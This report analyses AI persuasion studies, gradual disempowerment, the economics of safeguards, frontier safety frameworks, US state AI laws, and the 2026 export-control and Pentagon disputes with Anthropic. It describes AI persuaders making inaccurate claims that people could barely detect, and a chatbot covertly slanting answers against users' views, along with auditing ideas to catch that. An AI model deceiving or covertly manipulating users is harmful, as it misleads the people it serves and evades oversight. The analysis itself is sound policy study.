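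Job loss and concentrated power can arise without any harmful message. An insurer that asks a model to draft letters may employ fewer clerks next year, and a government may keep buying the best model available until one company supplies most of its advice. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can develop this way too, but the chatbot's company can at least see the person at risk.

A filter is useful only if it flags harmful requests more often than harmless ones. When the two look identical, it flags both at the same rate, so a flagged request is no more likely to be harmful than any other.

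### Two experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade others, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

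The 56 human persuaders were debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
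| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75), and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

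In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

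Survey experiments also pay people to sit through an argument, unlike everyday chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

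The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The 21 points are not comparable with the roughly 13 points in the British experiments, which measured average movement on a 100-point scale.

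### What a filter could have detected

A classifier could easily recognise that the AI in the British experiments was arguing about policy, but it would also flag a student asking for the case for a wealth tax or a charity drafting a leaflet. Checking facts is more promising. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract each claim and verify it by searching the web, and a developer could use a similar system to block false claims. This would be worthwhile in itself, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI limited to accurate claims would probably keep most of its advantage.

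The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before answering. A developer that imposed these limits on everyone would ruin the chatbot for most other purposes, and it would still argue as well as a champion debater, with as many people at once as its owner could reach. A developer could apply the limits only to political campaigns, but a campaign could switch to an open-weight model. Requiring campaigns to disclose that an AI is writing may not help much either, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

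The hidden persuasion would be harder still to filter, because the user's question is innocent and the answer is only slightly slanted. If the company that runs the chatbot is doing the persuading, it also controls the filter. An outside auditor would have a better chance of detecting it. The chatbot argued against whatever the user believed, so an auditor could express opposite views from two accounts, ask both the same question and see whether the answers were slanted in opposite directions. But this would require a law or contract giving auditors access.

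So far, AI persuasion seems to have had little effect on elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. One obstacle is getting people to talk at all. The Democratic firm's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, one for every 86 texts.

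Political groups also spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reported that Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, two Democrats mocked in such videos, both won, and that foreign campaigns struggled to find an audience. These results are weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements were mostly images and videos rather than conversations. Even a 1-point effect can matter. If hidden persuasion changed the minds of 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users, that would be a million people, and fewer votes than that can decide a close election.

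Persuasion also affects who holds power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the model. A ban on political persuasion would not prevent this, because the developer would decide what counts as political. A ban might also hurt outsiders such as Parsi more than candidates who can afford canvassers.

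### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could permanently lose control of its own societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people's interests both because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of output and consumer spending is about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse an order.

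Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper at most of this work. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on them falls behind its rivals. Income moves from workers to whoever owns the AI. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and on automated police and soldiers, so it has less to lose by neglecting its citizens.

Each loss makes the next more likely, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy and the state do, or they might become unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably, which the researchers think could end in extinction.

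AI can cause job loss without disobeying anyone, so the monitors and sandboxes that guard against disobedient agents would not prevent it. Misuse filters would not prevent it either, because a company that replaces workers with AI is using the AI as its developer intended.

The closest historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is badly overstated for the two Gulf states. The comparison is still relevant because their rulers do face weaker demands for representation. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this shift in revenue if they are established first.

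### Would people really lose control?

One objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that if shareholders own the companies and can replace the AI that runs them, power would pass to rich people rather than to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the argument convincing, writes in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that the economist Tyler Cowen's response to it rested on the same assumption. Mowshowitz replies that owners will let their AI systems act on their own because those who insist on supervising them will lose to those who don't. Even if Cowen is right, most people would still lose influence, and limits on use would do little about that either.

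Another objection is that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct aid to those who lose their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, makes this argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such aid would shift the burden to the state, leaving citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on their work. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes on that work matter so much here and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or withhold their labour.

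The argument also depends on how far AI progress goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios all assume the technology keeps improving without interruption. American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, which shows that the process had not gone far but doesn't rule it out, since the argument concerns AI that can do nearly all work. The weakest part is the claim that the loss would be irreversible. Voters and shareholders would see the changes over many years and have many chances to object, and the claim holds only if they never succeed.

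### Would any usage limit save jobs?

A filter can't protect jobs, because a clerk who uses AI to finish early and a manager who uses it to replace the clerk may send the same request. Broader limits could protect jobs in principle. Suppose, hypothetically, that an insurer employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each, and that AI can do one clerk's work for $5,000.

The government could require a person to approve every decision an AI makes. But if approving a decision takes a tenth as long as making it, an insurer with 100 clerks would need only ten of them to comply fully, and the other 90 would lose their jobs. The rule may still be valuable because it keeps people involved in decisions.

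A tax on AI use would have to exceed $45,000 per clerk replaced, or nine times the price of the AI, to make the clerks cheaper than the AI. A tax at that rate would also stop a small charity from using AI for work it could never have paid anyone to do. A ban on AI in insurance would save all 100 jobs until customers moved to cheaper foreign insurers. Limits on use can therefore preserve particular jobs, but only by giving up much of the savings from AI.

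### A safeguard good enough for the seller

Safeguards can also change what companies release. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release would earn the developer $2 billion and bring everyone else $3 billion in benefits. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, and the developer would bear a tenth of it. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer expects to lose $3 billion from accidents, so it doesn't release the system. If safeguards cut the chance to 10%, the developer expects to lose only $1 billion and releases the system, but society then expects $10 billion of damage against $5 billion of benefits. If the safeguards cut the chance to 3% instead,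 society expects to come out $2 billion ahead.

Let p be the chance of an accident, D the damage, a the share of the damage that the developer bears, B the developer's benefit and S everyone else's benefit. The developer releases the system when p is below B / (a × D), which is 20% in this example. Society gains only when p is below (B + S) / D, which is 5%. The valley is the range between 5% and 20%, where the developer releases the system even though society doesn't gain.

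This argument is more modest than the comparison of AI safety to a climber who is certain to fall, because it assumes only that developers pay for a small part of the harm they cause. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and arrangements for sharing very large profits. Legal liability would also narrow the valley, but it could make developers too cautious. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would wait until the chance fell below 2%, and society would miss some releases worth having.

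The paper does not address structural harm, though Guest and colleagues expect many of its points to apply there too. The valley is probably wider for structural harm. Nobody can prove which model led to a particular clerk losing a job, so *a* is close to zero and the developer has almost no financial reason to wait.

They also argue that developers try to make AI do what its master intends, but the master may intend harm. A totalitarian government with a perfectly obedient AI could watch its population more closely, with less risk of the system failing. This strengthens the argument about soldiers, because an obedient machine removes the chance that someone will refuse an order. Obedience is also part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

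Building AI that refuses bad orders from the people who control it is hard to reconcile with keeping AI under human control. Guest and colleagues would rather keep powerful systems away from malicious people by restricting large computing clusters and access to model weights. That could work against a criminal group, but it's of little use when the government that controls the restrictions is the one misusing AI.

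### What 76 experts expected in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four risks: weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical services, harm to democracy, and discrimination. The survey predates most of the evidence on today's safeguards. For each measure listed, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts across the four risks who agreed that it would work.

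| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Fixed limits on risk that halt development | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering requests and answers | 51% | 84% |

At least 70% of the experts backed incident reporting against each of weapons, harm to democracy and discrimination. Support for filtering varied the most, from barely half for one risk to 84% for another. The type of harm probably explains much of this gap, because the survey's examples of what to filter, such as malicious software and virus genomes, are much easier to recognise than a slanted answer or a biased hiring decision.

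The experts assumed that the law would require each measure and that developers would carry it out well, so these figures are closer to best-case estimates than to forecasts. Only 8% of the experts worked in industry. The survey did not cover job loss or concentrated power.

### Taxes, ownership and competition

People who worry about these harms mostly want to change who gets the money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, required human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for taxing the tokens that models process, and for doing so before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Mowshowitz supports a tax in principle but asks how anyone would separate AI income from human income once people work under an AI's direction.

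A more basic problem with a tax on AI is that it would shift the state's income from wages to AI, which is what weakens citizens' influence over the state. Giving people shares in the companies might avoid this, because a shareholder's income doesn't depend on the government's goodwill. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman has proposed something similar, taxing capital instead of labour and using the proceeds to distribute ownership. It also quotes Amodei, who like Altman runs a company that such taxes would hit, as saying that a universal basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

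Labour policy could reduce the cost of employing people. Wages carry income tax and social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI has few equivalent costs. But even if taxes made up a quarter of the cost of a clerk at the invented insurer, abolishing them would leave the clerk more than seven times as expensive as the AI. Lower taxes on work would help most where AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker.

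Competition law works against concentrated power by blocking mergers and stopping dominant companies from shutting out rivals. More suppliers would make it harder for any one company to decide which political positions AI will argue for. But more competition would also make AI cheaper, which would speed up the replacement of workers. Governments would therefore need separate policies for concentrated power and job loss.

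Supporters of targeted safeguards can fairly reply that they never claimed to solve these problems, and nobody presented the filters on Claude Fable 5 as protection for clerks' jobs or elections. But safeguards do affect these harms indirectly. The filters made Anthropic confident enough to release Fable 5 to the public, and ordinary public use is what replaces workers. Tiered access, which was meant to stop hackers, gave about 200 organisations the less restricted Mythos 5 and therefore an advantage over any competitors without it.

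## Who sets the limits, and who checks them?

AI companies wrote most of the limits described so far, and they can rewrite them. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the company enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts. A frontier safety framework contains the company's promises about its own conduct, including its capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one triggers. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe now build on these frameworks, so their wording has legal consequences.

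### What twelve companies promised

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In December 2025, six researchers at the organisation SaferAI graded them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

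The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the respective areas. OpenAI scored 33%, the median company 18% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and accept that low scores are natural in a young industry.

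The frameworks were vaguest about how well misuse safeguards must work. No company set a measurable standard, such as jailbreaks succeeding less than 1% of the time, and none showed that its safeguards would meet its own goals. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside check on those safeguards, and both left it optional. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. This is a marginal-risk argument, which holds that one more weakly protected model adds little to the existing risk. But if every company reasons this way, they will all end up with safeguards as weak as those of the least careful company.

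The scores measure companies' documents and don't cover their conduct. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. Its draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published a month after the model, no longer included them.

FAR.AI's jailbreak tests are another reason for caution. Google DeepMind scored 40% on misuse safeguards, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, but seven months later Gemini failed FAR.AI's minimal standard while Claude and GPT passed. The paper also predates Anthropic's current framework, issued in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

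### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes these promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how they apply safeguards, use outsiders to assess those safeguards, and review whether the safeguards are adequate before a release.

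The act doesn't require any particular safeguard or state how well one must work. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied. The duty to comply may even encourage vagueness. A company that promised to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% could be fined if the rate reached 2%, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The act does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so xAI would now have to explain why it removed its thresholds.

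Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most of the definitions of such an incident require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering its contractors' traffic probably wouldn't count, because nobody is known to have been harmed. The definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it excludes information available in similar form elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government.

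To answer opponents, legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York and Illinois have since copied much of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act, SB 315, in detail, and The Paypers summarised New York's RAISE Act in November 2026.

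| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits: January 1, 2028) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

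None of the three sets a minimum performance for a filter, and in December 2026 only California's is in force.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). At that rate, $1 million covers about 35 minutes. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than a fine, through lost customers and investors.

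Illinois adds an auditor, who must be competent in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that a candid report could become evidence against the company in an investigation, which gives developers a reason to argue over the wording.

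An audit of this kind could have exposed the contractor gap, because an auditor can ask for records that outside testers never see. It would do less about a framework with weak commitments, because the auditor checks compliance with the act, which lets the company choose its level of protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also barred its cities from making their own AI rules.

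The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and to going ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The American state laws set no such standard for how safeguards perform. But the developer proposes the criteria for "acceptable", and because the code is voluntary, a company may show compliance another way.

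### The government suspends Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government had no law for blocking an unsafe model, so it used export controls. On June 12, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models down for everyone.

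The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It issued the order in a private letter to one company rather than a published rule. In Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland called the order the US government's most significant intervention so far in how an AI company operates. They also reported doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all.

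Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop every developer from releasing new models, because nobody can make one that resists all jailbreaks. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

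David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a different account. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Hacker News collected reports that the partner was Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. It also cited a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to a model. If that fear was the real motive, the dispute over the jailbreak was partly irrelevant, and a better filter would not have removed the concern.

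The evidence released later favours Anthropic on the jailbreak. One of the flaws in Amazon's report came with code showing how to exploit it, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also said that government testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. However, this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and the government has not published its own.

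The dispute ended by negotiation. On June 26, the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained the extra cybersecurity filter. It also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic therefore accepted continuing government involvement in its releases without any new law.

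OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before a wider release. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". In CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) saw the episode as a sign that the country lacked a consistent framework for regulating AI.

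Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

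Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have let both sides argue about something other than each other's motives. Its weakness is that the companies writing it also make the products it would be used to rate.

### The Pentagon refuses a company's limits

In June the administration complained that Anthropic's limits were too weak, three months after objecting that they were too strict. In the earlier dispute, the company was renegotiating a contract with the Defense Department and wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The government had reportedly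 never before publicly applied it to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two different laws. A federal judge paused the designation, but on April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to do so. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

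The majority's reasoning applies to other developers besides Anthropic. Safeguards on a closed-weight model work because the developer can change how the model behaves and refuse some uses. If that ability makes a supplier a danger to national security, then any developer that sells to the military and keeps control of its safeguards is one too.

The government has a serious case, because an army can't easily rely on a tool that a private company might restrict in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The case for Anthropic is that its limits covered uses for which the law has few rules. A company can decline to build a product it thinks dangerous, and the government is free to buy from someone else, but the designation went further than that.

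Amodei would prefer legislation to set the limits. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues that courts, legislators and senior officers should oversee autonomous weapons, since the weapons may carry out unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. Without such a law, usage policies are among the few limits on military uses like these, and a government customer can refuse to accept them. State law would not help, since states cannot easily regulate the military and California's SB 53 expressly exempts lawful federal activity.

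### Do the leading companies gain from the rules?

Critics suspect that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. Cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, threaten American developers' subscription business. A September 2026 report by Mozilla estimated that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of American calls for a slower pace "very suspicious", because Chinese models were undercutting American prices.

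Von Thun believes that many of the views are "very genuinely held", and Loke attributes the calls to a mix of safety concerns and commercial anxiety. But both object to who writes the rules. Von Thun would rather have public bodies write them, as the EU does, and add competition rules that stop AI companies from locking in their customers.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the existing state laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden Anthropic and OpenAI and largely spare small competitors. Anthropic supported all three laws. Its caution has also lost it business, most visibly when users complained about Fable 5's filters.

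The objection is stronger against a rule that the leaders already satisfy. If Congress made FAR.AI's test compulsory, Anthropic and OpenAI would pay almost nothing extra, while Google and SpaceXAI would have to rebuild their defences. They can afford to, and the defences would protect the public whoever proposed the rule. So an advocate's motive is a reason to check the evidence for a rule, not to reject the rule. A ban on open-weight models needs the closest check, because it would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors and its safety benefits are harder to show.

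### A power to block releases

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly asked governments for transparency. Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview have made the danger concrete. He wants Congress to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk.

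The outsiders could be a public agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He also wants developers to secure their model weights and report incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* called these ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of locking in its dominance. That criticism would be fair where small companies are concerned, because Amodei's essay sets the threshold for testing by computing power and, unlike the state laws, mentions no exemption based on revenue.

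In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a three-part test for extraordinary intervention, which can be used to judge such a power. The table applies the test to three of the measures described above.

| Measure | Acts on predicted harm | Burdens people who did not cause the harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Yes | Lightly | No |
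| Amodei's power to block releases | Mostly, though AI-assisted hacking is already happening | Yes | No, if Congress grants it |
| The June 2026 export order | Yes | Yes, including every user | Yes |

Amodei's proposal is less extraordinary than the order imposed on his own company, and he would probably agree that this is its main attraction. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some value in testing before release, and they support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. But they would object to giving officials a veto. They expect such restrictions to escalate, so they ask supporters to state in advance where they would stop.

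Amodei does so only in part. The four risks do set a boundary, but he also writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that stricter measures might then be necessary. He sees this as adjusting the rules to the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as the escalation they predicted. They would put more of the effort into resilience, which doesn't require anyone to decide which models the public may use.

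The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because aircraft regulators can work from a numerical limit on failures and decades of crash records. SaferAI's researchers found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability of a given harm, and Amodei's essay does not propose a figure either. Unless Congress defined "unacceptable", officials would have to decide case by case, much as they did in June.
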